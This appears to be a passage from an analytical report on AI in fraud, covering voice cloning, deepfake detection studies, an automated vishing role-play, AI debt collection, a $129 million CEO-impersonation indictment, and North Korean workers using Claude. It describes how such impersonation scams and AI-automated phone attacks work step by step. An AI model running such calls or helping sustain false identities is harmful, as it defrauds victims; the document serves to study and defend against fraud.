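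Losses from invoice and chief executive fraud are harder to explain by AI alone. British losses fell, even though language models can write a convincing email from a supplier. In the United States, business email compromise losses reported by people aged 60 and over rose from $385 million in 2024 to $568 million in 2025. The American category is wider, so the two are not directly comparable, but criminals had access to much the same models in both countries. This suggests that something besides AI, such as payment checks or reporting habits, had a large effect on the figures.

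Banks often cannot establish even where a fraud began. In UK Finance data based on what victims told their banks, the share of losses with no identifiable starting point rose from 4% in 2022 to 24% in 2025. A victim who does not know whether the criminal first found them through an advertisement or a data breach is unlikely to know whether a language model was involved.

### More victims or cheaper fraud?

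Many organisations blame AI for the rise in losses. A comment published by UK Finance (2026) alongside the annual figures says that criminals are using AI to industrialise their work and drive up this kind of fraud. The consumer group Which? (2026) cites the growth in transfers abroad and between accounts at the same bank as a sign of more sophisticated AI scams, although the route a payment takes doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the messages.

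Companies that sell fraud detection make similar claims. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin wrote a foreword to the UK Finance report, where BioCatch reports 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions. Better detection could explain part of that increase, and the count does not separate attempts that used AI from the rest. These companies also profit when banks worry about fraud. Their data may help identify new kinds of attack but are weak evidence of how much money AI has helped criminals steal.

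The evidence best supports the view that AI has so far mostly reduced the work needed to run old frauds. Insiders and OpenAI both describe workers doing familiar jobs faster, with the same false romances and fake trading platforms as before. That could still raise losses. If translation lets a compound in Myanmar work in Portuguese, it can target people in Brazil it couldn't reach before, and a worker who saves an hour a day can talk to more of them.

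If criminals spend the savings on reaching more people, the number of victims should rise faster than the average loss. In the United States, complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025 and total losses by 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%. In Britain, investment fraud cases rose by 26% and total losses by 40%, so the average loss rose by about 11%. Cases rose faster than the average loss in both countries, which is consistent with this explanation, but more advertising or a greater willingness to report would have the same effect.

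The Poipet network was still recruiting workers, and its members used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs with flights, meals and accommodation included. If AI were mainly replacing workers, compounds should be hiring fewer of them.

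## Cloned voices and automated phone callers

Scam compounds do most of their work in writing, but fraudsters have long used the telephone too. Voice phishing is phishing by telephone or voice message, and AI can help with it in two ways. A criminal can impersonate somebody the victim knows by using a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. A criminal can also have a language model handle the whole call, which mainly saves labour.

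### How software imitates a voice or a face

Text-to-speech software reads written words aloud. Voice conversion makes one person's speech sound as if another person said it. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes how both work.

Text-to-speech software first works out how to say the text, for example by turning "£1.99" into "one pound ninety nine". A model then predicts a compact description of the sound, and another program turns that description into audio. Many recent systems predict the description much as a language model writes text. They divide speech into slices of a few hundredths of a second, represent each slice with codes from a fixed list, and predict the next codes from the text and the preceding codes. A five-second sentence may need 250 to 400 slices.

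To clone a voice, the user also gives the model a recording of the target, sometimes only three seconds long, and the model continues in a similar voice without further training. King points out that such a short sample conveys the physical sound of a voice but little of the person's accent. VALL-E, a research system, failed to reproduce Scottish accents in its own demonstrations. Executives who give interviews leave much longer recordings online, which a criminal could use to train a closer copy.

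These systems generate speech partly at random, so they occasionally skip a word, repeat one or add stray sounds. A criminal preparing a voicemail can discard recordings with these errors, but on a live call the victim hears them.

Voice conversion suits live impersonation better because a person does the talking. The software picks out the words, removes as much of the speaker's own voice as it can, and rebuilds the speech in the target's voice. King cites recent systems whose developers report delays of 50 to 71 milliseconds, short enough for normal conversation. At that speed, the software can do little more with timing and intonation than copy the speaker's. A criminal may therefore speak in the finance director's voice but keep his own pauses and stress.

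Live face replacement works the same way. For each frame of video, the software finds the criminal's face, measures its expression and angle, and generates the impersonated person's face to match. It then blends the new face into the picture and passes the result to the calling program as if it came from the camera. Because it must do this many times a second, it has less time to perfect each frame than software that edits a recording. The result is a live deepfake, which is synthetic video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Criminals have used live deepfakes to pose as executives on calls.

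### Why automated callers pause

Most developers build automated callers by connecting three programs: speech recognition turns the other person's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and text-to-speech software reads it out. They also need a way to detect when the other person has finished speaking. Some newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-Live, take in and produce sound directly.

Across ten languages, the most common gap between speakers in conversation is 0 to 200 milliseconds, according to research cited in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026). People can reply this quickly only because they plan their reply while the other person is still talking. An automated caller built from a chain of programs usually has to wait for the end of the sentence, and each program then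 adds its own delay.

Popoca Moran and colleagues played the same 47 recordings of a haulier to three automated callers that negotiated freight prices. The median wait for an answer was 2.4 seconds with GPT-Live, and 2.6 and 3.1 seconds with two pipelines built around GPT-4.1 mini, excluding any delay on the telephone network. Using another program, for example to check a price, added about a second. A three-second pause after "Which department are you calling from?" could easily make a victim suspicious, although a filler such as "one moment" can cover part of it.

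The callers also had trouble with the small noises people make to show they are listening. The chains stopped talking at almost every "uh-huh", and in 5 of 30 calls they treated an "ok" spoken over them as agreement to a deal. GPT-Live never did this in 15 calls. It also misheard about 3% of money amounts, compared with about 13% for the chains. Mishearing numbers would hinder a criminal too, since a card number with one wrong digit is useless.

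### Can listeners recognise a clone?

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs' commercial service. They asked 304 listeners whether two clips came from the same person, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners typically said "same person" about 80% of the time. They said so only about 11% of the time when the clips came from two real people with similar voices, so they were not just giving that answer to every pair.

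A separate group of 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The clips averaged about five seconds, and the listeners had never met the speakers. Someone who has worked with the finance director for ten years might notice more, but would probably not be listening for a fake.

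Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. The evidence is thin, because their follow-up test had only 30 listeners and could not separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity. The advice may also work poorly against voice conversion, because the person behind the cloned voice is speaking spontaneously.

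*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared clones with generic AI voices that imitate no particular person. Each of its three tests had 50 British listeners, and the AI voices again came from ElevenLabs.

| Voices in the test | Real voices called human | Clones called human | Generic AI voices called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic | 81% | – | 41% |
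| Real and cloned | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Percentages like these mix two things, how well listeners can hear a difference and how readily they call any voice human. Researchers separate the two with a measure of discriminability called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(share of real voices called human) − *z*(share of AI voices called human)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A listener who calls the same percentage of real and AI voices human, whether 60% or 100%, has a *d′* of zero, because the answers contain no information about which voices are real. A listener who calls 69% of real voices and 31% of AI voices human has a *d′* of about 1.

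The average *d′* was 0.10 in the test of real and cloned voices, not clearly different from zero, and 1.30 in the test with generic AI voices. The clones were probably harder to tell from real voices because they copied real people, including small irregularities that generic voices lack. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and background noise from all the clips and regenerated any AI clips with obvious faults, so the results apply best to carefully prepared recordings.

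*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested voices in a scam, which neither earlier study did. People and generic AI voices read the same opening lines of calls from a supposed bank, tax office, lottery and game show, and 22 listeners judged 16 clips as human or AI. Only 37.5% of their answers were correct, and *d′*, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was close to zero. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones.

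Bhatti and colleagues conclude that the listeners did worse than chance, but their scoring does not support this because it counted "uncertain" answers as wrong. Listeners who answered "uncertain" a quarter of the time and guessed the rest would have scored exactly 37.5%. The near-zero *d′* is more useful, and means that listeners were about as likely to answer "AI" for a human clip as for an AI one.

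Even that result depends on very few voices, since two AI voices and two men supplied all 16 clips. If the men read their lines stiffly, listeners could have mistaken them for machines. The scripts also included "uh" and "um", which many listeners took as proof of a human speaker. Larger tests are needed to show whether generic voices are usually this convincing in a scam, particularly as Lavan's listeners spotted them fairly well. The finding about hesitations is still useful because they are easy to add to a script.

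### Doubting real voices

In Lavan's tests, listeners judged the same 40 real recordings to be human 81% of the time when they heard them alongside generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time alongside clones. The convincing clones had apparently made people doubt the real voices.

A much larger study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), supports this finding. In an online game, 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech systems and from real speakers. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. But they accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7%. Fakes from commercial systems were the hardest to spot, and players recognised 61.3% of them.

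Müller and Choong interpret the change as growing distrust of recorded speech. That is plausible, but the newer game included real recordings from collections that did not exist in 2021, and some of these may have sounded odder. The players also chose to take part and knew that about half the clips were fake.

Almost all phone calls outside the game are genuine, which makes judging by ear even less useful. Suppose one in 1,000 calls that seem to come from a colleague is fake. With the accuracy measured in the game, an employee would have a 71% chance of catching it but would also reject about 359 of the 999 genuine calls. No office could work like that, so people would soon go back to trusting what they hear.

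Practice helps a little. Players in the game learned the right answer after every clip, and their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after 15. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

### Does video make fakes easier to spot?

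A video call gives the victim more to check, such as whether the lips match the words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that fakes combining video, sound and text appear easier to detect than fakes that use only text or sound.

The studies behind such conclusions vary widely. Barrington and colleagues summarise earlier studies, including some in which people were only slightly better than chance at judging whether videos of people talking were real, and a large one in which they were right at least 80% of the time. The large study used political speeches, and viewers may know well how a famous politician looks and talks. An accounts clerk may have met the head of the parent company once or never, and so have less to compare a fake against.

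In an experiment reported in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), people did better than chance at detecting both AI-generated faces and AI-generated voices, but skill at one did not carry over to the other. An employee who is good at spotting AI faces may therefore still miss a cloned voice.

None of these experiments put people on a live call with a fake. A live fake should be harder to perfect than a recording, and the victim can ask it something unexpected. But people are used to video calls freezing and sound lagging behind the lips, so they will often blame the connection for a fake's flaws.

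### What an automated caller obtained in a role-play

Recognising an AI voice matters less if people will help the caller anyway. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ViKing, an automated caller built on GPT-4 Turbo. Speech systems have improved a lot since then, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

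The researchers hired 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them a sheet of fictitious public and confidential information. Each person received three calls. Two were harmless, such as a courier asking for the address. In the third, the caller invented a reason to ask for the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or social security number. Participants did not know that the callers were AI. The researchers divided them into four groups of 60, with increasingly explicit warnings.

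| What participants heard beforehand | Gave away confidential information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 77% |
| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 58% |
| The same, with examples of confidential information | 38% |
| A stronger warning, and news that criminals had already deceived the company by phone | 33% |

In total, 124 people (52%) gave the caller the information it asked for. The rate was 61% for the chief executive's number, 50% for the social security number and 44% for the password. Of the other 116 people, 48 did not refuse but offered to pass the caller to a colleague or asked for the request by email, and the caller then hung up. An employee can therefore stop such a call by routinely giving either response, without having to decide whether the caller is genuine.

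After the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Hindsight may have inflated that figure, as it may have in the WhatsApp experiment. But if the figure is right, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed something had recognised an AI at some point during the three calls. Many companies use automated callers for ordinary business, so recognising one is not in itself a reason to refuse its requests.

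The disclosure rates do not predict what real secretaries would do, because participants had nothing to lose and their job in the role-play was to help callers. The experiment also had no human callers for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI was better or worse than a person at getting the information.

The caller's mistakes mostly came from gaps in its knowledge and poor timing. When one participant asked whether it knew the chief executive's name, it made one up, and the participant ended the call. It also tended to interrupt people while they were spelling out a password. Longer calls succeeded less often, perhaps because they gave people more time to notice such problems.

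A fraudulent call lasted 109 seconds on average and cost about 39 cents, 72% of it for speech synthesis. Using Heiding and colleagues' wage figures, paying a person for the same call would cost about 7 cents at the global average wage and $1.05 in the United States. In 2024, an automated caller was therefore cheaper than an American worker but not cheaper than the workers many scam operations use. This comparison leaves out the time people spend dialling and waiting for an answer, and speech synthesis may now cost less.

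### Debt collectors who had to get real money

In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls that asked people to pay their own money. A large Chinese online lender used both AI and human callers to press borrowers who had missed a payment. The AI could understand speech, answer questions and ask borrowers to promise to pay.

The lender left debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with the AI permanently and passed larger ones to human callers within six days. Borrowers just above and just below that limit should be very similar, so the difference in their repayments mostly reflects who called them. About a month after the due date, the AI had recovered 9 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. A year later, the gap was still about 5 points.

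The lender also ran a randomised experiment with larger debts. AI called half the borrowers for the first few days before people took over, and people called the other half throughout. By the fifth day the AI was 12 points behind. Human callers then closed most of the gap, but a year later the borrowers who had first heard from the AI had still repaid about 1% less. They were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. A poor first call by an inexperienced person did not have these lasting effects.

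Promises may explain part of the difference. In the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a person, and those who did promise the AI were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to a machine and less ashamed of breaking a promise to it.

This explanation assumes that borrowers realised the caller was a machine, which was probably easy to tell. The system dates from about 2021, and its biggest improvement came between August and October of that year, more than a year before ChatGPT. Callers built on today's language models sound more natural and handle a far wider range of excuses. The trial is good evidence that people resist a machine that asks for money, but it is a poor guide to how much a modern one would collect.

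The lasting damage would also matter less to most criminals than to a lender. A fraudster posing as a tax official needs only one payment, so he needn't care whether the victim answers the next call. The damage would matter in a romance-baiting scam, where the victim pays repeatedly.

### Callers with something attractive to offer

An earlier field experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019), summarised in *Selling in the Wild* (2026), had a very different result. AI callers offered borrowers a loan renewal. When the callers did not reveal that they were AI, they sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they revealed it at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

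Many borrowers wanted the renewal they were offered, and Choi and colleagues note that the decision took less than a minute. Debt collection, by contrast, asks people to do something unpleasant. A fraudulent call about a prize or a profitable investment resembles the renewal offer, while one demanding unpaid tax resembles debt collection, so automated callers may do better with the first kind. The effect of disclosure also matters, because a criminal would not volunteer that the caller is an AI.

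Evidence on callers built on language models is more limited. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes one modelled on recordings of successful salespeople. It matched people in routine parts of a call but was worse at complex persuasion. A caller like this would be able to check a victim's name and bank, but perhaps not to calm someone who has become suspicious.

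*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest recent trial, which randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and they offered jobs to 12% more of the applicants interviewed by the AI than of those interviewed by a person. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% chose the AI.

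The applicants had good reason to cooperate because they wanted a job, so the trial is weak evidence about persuading people to pay. It does show that people will answer a machine's questions at length when they might get a job. A criminal posing as a recruiter could exploit that willingness to collect personal information, even if the victim did not believe the interviewer was human.

### Does AI's advantage in text carry over to speech?

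The models that beat champion debaters in writing lost their lead once the researchers limited them to short messages at a human pace. A phone call imposes similar limits and adds a pause of two or three seconds before each reply. The models' usual messages would each take about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen to a stranger for that long without interrupting.

In about half of ViKing's calls, its replies averaged more than 15 seconds, although the researchers had told the model to be concise. One participant called it too wordy.

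Speech may help a persuader in other ways. Lavan and colleagues cite research in which people saw a speaker as more human when they heard the words than when they read them. In their own tests, listeners rated generic AI voices as slightly more trustworthy than real ones, even though they often recognised the AI voices as artificial. Choi and colleagues cite another lender whose phone calls worked better than letters, especially when the caller had a likeable voice. Human fraudsters can benefit from these effects too, so they make the telephone more dangerous without giving AI a clear advantage over people.

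None of these trials tested the same AI agent in both text and speech. The evidence tentatively suggests that a current automated caller could do about as well as an ordinary human caller on a short, routine call, but worse once the victim objects or asks for proof. An operation that already has skilled callers would gain more from voice conversion than from automated callers, because its staff could do the persuading in a voice the victim trusts.

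## The $129 million fake-executive case

Federal prosecutors in New York allege that a group used AI to imitate the voices, and sometimes the faces, of chief executives, and that a person posing as a lawyer then told employees where to send the money. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) announced the charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit on 5 November 2026 in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, which put the losses at $129 million. No court has tested these allegations, and the law presumes the three men innocent unless they are convicted.

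The charges are in an indictment, a formal accusation that a grand jury approves after hearing the prosecution's evidence but usually not the defence's. Each man faces seven counts, covering wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and conspiracy. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) gives the maximum sentence as 104 years, the total of the maximums for all counts. Police arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain in June and August and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom in September, and American requests to extradite them are pending. According to the Associated Press (*3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, 2026), lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond to questions, and it was unclear whether Hazan had a lawyer.

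### How much the group allegedly took

The scheme allegedly ran from July 2024 to February 2026. Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of companies, and they list the losses of six. *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (ABC News, 2026) reports all six losses.

| Company | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11.58 million |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5.24 million |
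| Hospital system, Missouri | $4.83 million |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4.64 million |
| Hospital system, California | $2.97 million |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2.68 million |

These losses add up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. If the other victims lost similar amounts, about 24 companies paid. That would be a success rate of about 1% or less, given at least 2,000 targets. The true number of victims could be quite different, because prosecutors may have listed unusually large losses.

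The case also suggests that official statistics miss much of this kind of fraud. In the FBI's figures for 2025, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $30 million of business email compromise losses. If the group took its $129 million at a steady rate, it took about $77 million in 2025. Some victims were outside the United States and others may never have complained to the FBI, so the two figures should not match exactly, but the difference is large.

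The UK company's alleged loss of roughly £9 million is also hard to reconcile with UK Finance's figures, which show only £5.6 million of chief executive impersonation fraud in the whole of 2025. The loss may have occurred in 2024, when the total was £11.9 million, or the money may have been sent from an account abroad. The bank may also have recorded it as another type of fraud.

### One approach, step by step

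On 8 October 2024, an employee at a large New York investment bank received an email in the chief executive's name about a confidential deal. The email came through an electronic signature service, with a confidentiality agreement attached. It also named an outside lawyer for the employee to call about a compliance discussion later that day. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the approach from the text of the indictment.

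The signature service made the email harder to check because such services send notifications from their own addresses. An employee who looks at the sender's address will see a familiar company, but not who wrote the message. The pretext of a secret takeover also explained why the request was unusual. The workers surveyed by Francia and colleagues often distrusted emails that arrived through the wrong channel, but an employee who believes a takeover is secret expects requests about it to bypass the normal channels.

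The confidentiality agreement discouraged the employee from asking anyone else about the request, because even mentioning it to a colleague would look like a breach of contract. Real takeovers involve such agreements too, because people who know about a deal in advance could trade illegally on the information. An employee who knows something about company law may therefore find the secrecy more convincing than one who knows nothing.

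Prosecutors say that after the email, the group usually tried to arrange a phone or video call, in which they used AI to imitate the chief executive. A cautious employee might well want to hear the boss's voice before sending millions of dollars. The call seems to provide that check, but the criminals arrange it and control who answers.

Next, a man posing as a lawyer telephoned. According to Brinsa, the group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, often among the 50 largest in the world. An employee who looked up the name would find a genuine profile, which would confirm that the lawyer existed, but not that he was the caller. Calling the firm's main number would have shown whether he was, but an employee who has just found a convincing profile may feel no need to check further.

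The lawyer also made the story more believable because he seemed to be an independent witness. Suppose an employee thinks a request is equally likely to be genuine or fraudulent, and an independent lawyer is ten times as likely to confirm a genuine deal as a false one. After the lawyer confirms the deal, the employee should put the odds that it is genuine at ten to one, or about 91%. But if the criminals supply the lawyer, he will confirm the deal every time, so his word should leave the odds at one to one. The employee's mistake is to count two members of the same group as separate sources.

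Soall allegedly posed mainly as lawyers from the United Kingdom and kept a handwritten script for these calls. The script included legal reasons for the secrecy and an answer in case the employee asked which colleagues already knew about the deal. The answer was attributed to the chief executive, so an employee who then asked a colleague would seem to be going behind the boss's back.

Finally, the lawyer gave the employee the payment instructions. The lawyer was a natural person to supply them, since law firms often handle the money in large transactions. In supplier fraud, a changed account number can be a warning because the company has the old one on file, but a one-off takeover has no old account to compare. By this stage, everyone the employee could ask without breaking the supposed secrecy was part of the fraud.

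### Why one bank kept its money

Edelson (2026) reports in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* that the New York employee believed the story and authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the operations department, which processes payments, stopped it. Prosecutors say the bank in Rhode Island lost $2.68 million in the same way about a month later.

The deception succeeded on its target at both banks, but in New York somebody outside the conversation could still stop the payment. The operations staff had presumably signed no confidentiality agreement and spoken to no lawyer. They saw the transfer without the week of reassurance, or in this case the day, that can make a strange payment seem reasonable.

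Two cases cannot prove that this second group of staff caused the different outcomes. Brinsa notes that the indictment does not explain why they stepped in, and the published accounts do not describe the Rhode Island bank's controls. Staff there may have reviewed the payment and let it through. The New York staff may have noticed something specific, such as an account name that did not match the supposed deal, or they may have been lucky.

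The group's choice of targets suggests that it wanted to avoid such reviews. It typically approached people in accounting who could approve a large transfer. A more junior employee might be easier to frighten, but would have to involve a manager who had not heard the story. The indictment gives less detail about how most attempts failed. Thousands of companies apparently lost nothing, and many of their employees may have ignored the email.

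### What AI did and what people did

Prosecutors say AI was used to imitate the chief executives' voices and images. The Justice Department's announcement calls the technology "super intelligence", a term that usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The indictment uses the term "artificial intelligence", according to Brinsa. Imitating a voice requires nothing close to superintelligence, and criminals were apparently doing it years ago. *Deepfake of CEO's voice used to steal thousands in U.K. cybercrime* (Holmes, 2019) describes an employee who transferred $243,000 after hearing an AI imitation of a chief executive.

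It is less clear how much AI the false lawyers used. According to *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers*, on the blog Bot Mutiny (2026), the announcement refers to using AI to imitate both executives and lawyers. But the more detailed allegation is that Soall played lawyers himself, with notes on paper. Both could be true, because voice conversion would let him speak in somebody else's voice. He would have had little need for it, however, since an employee who had never met a lawyer would not know the lawyer's voice, and a suitable accent and some knowledge of takeovers would be enough.

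None of these accounts says that the group used a language model. Brinsa quotes the first email and parts of the lawyer's script without attributing either to AI, and Bot Mutiny notes that the announcement does not identify the tools. A language model could have drafted the emails or found suitable employees, but the accounts contain no evidence that one did. The handwritten script does not rule this out, because someone could have copied a model's text by hand.

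A language model would not have saved the group much money. Heiding and colleagues spent about 23 minutes researching each person by hand. At that speed, researching 2,000 employees would take one person about 770 hours, or 19 weeks of full-time work. Even at the average American wage, that would cost about $27,000, or 0.02% of $129 million. Cheap research matters far more to a criminal who expects $136 from each victim than to one who expects several million.

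It is also uncertain how much the voice cloning mattered. The published accounts of the New York attempt mention the email and the lawyer but no call from the imitated chief executive, so that employee may have authorised the transfer without hearing a cloned voice. At other companies, a call may have persuaded someone who doubted the email. To measure the effect of the calls, a researcher would need to know how often employees paid with and without one, and the indictment does not provide those rates.

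The laundering required people and bank accounts. Prosecutors say the money went to accounts in nine countries, including Spain, Singapore and China, and that the group then converted it into cryptocurrency. They accuse Hazan and Sheetrit mainly of laundering. Hazan allegedly boasted of having laundered more than $400 million in three years. His boast is poor evidence of the amount, but if it were even roughly true, most of that money would have come from outside this case.

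### How a fake meeting deceived Arup

AI played a larger part in the fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm that lost about $25 million in early 2024. A finance employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with the supposed chief financial officer and several other people who looked and sounded like colleagues. Hong Kong police said all of them were fake. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

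Both frauds used secrecy to keep the employee from checking with others, and both supplied extra people to confirm the story. At Arup, they were deepfakes of colleagues. Seeing several colleagues in on the secret can be very reassuring, because the employee expects them to object if anything is wrong. But the police believed that the criminals prepared the video in advance from public recordings. If so, the deepfakes could not have answered an unexpected question.

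The false lawyer in the 2026 case could answer questions because he was a person. He also did not have to resemble anyone the employee knew. But the criminals need somebody who can improvise as a lawyer, and that person can handle only one call at a time. That limit probably matters little when each theft is worth several million dollars.

Arup's loss was more than twice the largest one listed in the New York case. It also involved many more payments, 15 in all, and somebody could have intervened at any of them. The employee was rightly suspicious at first, but tried to resolve the doubt in a meeting that the criminals had set up. Contacting head office exposed the fraud afterwards, and would have exposed it before the first transfer.

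### Impersonations that failed

An attempt to deceive Ferrari failed in July 2024 because an executive asked the caller a personal question. Bloomberg reported that someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, had sent the executive WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition. A caller then imitated Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation, and the caller hung up when asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier.

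The question worked because the answer was recent, private and known to both men. Asking for the date of the last annual meeting would have been much weaker, since anyone can look that up. But a criminal who has read the executive's messages might know the book, and a caller who doesn't know it can claim to be in a hurry. Few accounts employees have a shared memory with the chief executive to ask about, and fewer still would feel comfortable testing him. A callback check avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on what the caller knows.

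The Ferrari executive also had more standing than most targets. Someone who regularly discusses books with the chief executive can probably risk annoying him. An employee whose boss is asking for help for the first time has much more to lose by appearing suspicious, and may also be flattered by the promise of a part in an important deal.

In an earlier case, the imitation was bad enough to give the target plenty of reason for doubt. In 2021, the American company Ozy Media was seeking investment from Goldman Sachs. Prosecutors alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ozy Media and Its Founder Carlos Watson Indicted* that Watson's colleague Samir Rao posed as an executive of an online video service on a call with the bank. Rao disguised his voice with a telephone app while Watson, in the same room, texted him instructions. A jury convicted Watson of fraud in 2024, and President Trump commuted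 his sentence the following year.

The app altered Rao's voice without copying the real executive's. *Ex-Goldman Banker Says Obviously Fake Ozy Call Left Mind 'Blown'* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that a banker on the call testified that she had instantly heard a voice that did not sound human. Shortly after the call, a Goldman employee contacted the real executive, who confirmed that he had not taken part. Goldman cancelled a planned $35 million investment.

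A current voice clone would probably have sounded far more natural than Rao's app. The real executive would still have given the same answer, but staff might not have thought to ask him. Staff who check only when a voice sounds wrong will check less often as the imitations improve.

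## North Korean remote workers who rely on AI to hold jobs

A North Korean who takes a remote job under a false name has to convince managers and colleagues every working day, sometimes for months, whereas a scammer posing as a chief executive has to be believed only until an employee sends the money. North Korea's government has run such remote-work schemes for years to earn foreign currency despite international sanctions. Its IT workers, many of them based in China or Russia, pose as people of other nationalities, get jobs with Western companies and pass their wages on to the state.

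Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how some of these workers used Claude both to get jobs at technology companies and to do them. Anthropic used public reporting and information that other organisations shared privately as starting points, and found a large number of accounts. The workers' use of Claude is probably the clearest known case of AI supporting a long deception through ordinary work communication.

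### What the model did at each stage

Besides using Claude, the workers pay people to help them. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) summarises a notice about these people that the FBI published in October 2026. The table combines the two accounts, which describe different groups of workers, so no single worker necessarily had all this help.

| Stage | Help from Claude | Help from people |
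|---|---|---|
| Building an identity | Inventing a career history and a portfolio of projects | Stolen, bought or borrowed identities |
| Applying | Fitting CVs and cover letters to each job | Freelancers who applied for as many jobs as possible |
| Interviews | Practice, draft answers and live help in coding tests | Freelancers and Americans who took interviews for them |
| Messages to colleagues | Writing emails and explaining workplace customs | Americans who appeared on camera in meetings |
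| The work itself | Writing, fixing and explaining code | Freelancers who did assignments for part of the salary |

Anthropic illustrates the requests with examples its staff made up. In one, a user asks what a text smiley means, and in another, the user can't follow a colleague's remark about the first picnic of the season. Misunderstanding small talk like this could expose a worker posing as an American sooner than a coding mistake would, since every programmer makes mistakes.

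Most of the activity was programming. Anthropic classed 61% of the activity as work on the parts of websites and apps that users see, 26% as general programming, 3% as work on servers and 10% as interview preparation. Workplace messages have no category of their own, so the figures don't show how much of the workers' communication Claude wrote.

Anthropic also estimates that about 80% of the usage was consistent with already having a job. The workers therefore used Claude far more to keep jobs than to get them, and mainly for programming. This programming help probably also aided the deception, because colleagues judge a remote developer largely by whether the code works.

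A person also stayed in charge of the conversation. The agent in the WhatsApp experiment needed extra software to remember earlier conversations, but a remote worker can remember what he told his manager last week and ask Claude for help with just the next reply. The case shows that a person with a language model can keep up a false professional identity, but it is not evidence that an AI agent could do so alone.

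### Could the workers have kept the jobs without AI?

Anthropic says the workers did not appear able to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without Claude. North Korea used to spend years training each worker, which limited how many it could send. In a summary of the report, Anthropic (2025) makes the stronger claim that AI has eliminated this constraint.

According to Anthropic, the workers' prompts show that they needed step-by-step guidance for basic parts of a web page and help with routine debugging. In one of the made-up examples, a user asks Claude to explain the code for the user's own settings page. An experienced engineer would rarely need to ask that, but outsiders cannot check how typical such requests were, because Anthropic has not published the real prompts.

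Asking a language model for help also doesn't prove that a worker couldn't do the job without it. Skilled programmers give routine work to language models to save time, and a worker with two or three secret jobs has even more reason to. Convenience is less likely to explain why a worker would ask what a smiley means. The evidence that these workers needed help with English and office culture is therefore stronger than the evidence that they couldn't program.

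Anthropic banned the accounts, which could have shown whether the workers depended on Claude. If they did, their work should have suffered immediately, unless they switched to another company's model. Anthropic does not report whether any of them missed deadlines or lost their jobs. It relies on public reporting for its statement that some worked at Fortune 500 companies.

The accounts may not represent the wider workforce either, because the workers who need the most help probably use Claude most. A well-trained North Korean engineer who writes his own code might hardly appear in Anthropic's data.

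Anthropic acknowledges that the scheme began before language models came into use, and one American prosecution covers conduct from 2019, about three years before ChatGPT was released. Those earlier workers managed without AI by relying on their training. The claim that AI now lets less qualified people do the job is plausible and fits the requests Anthropic describes. Models have become much better at programming since the report came out, so a worker today would probably need less skill still.

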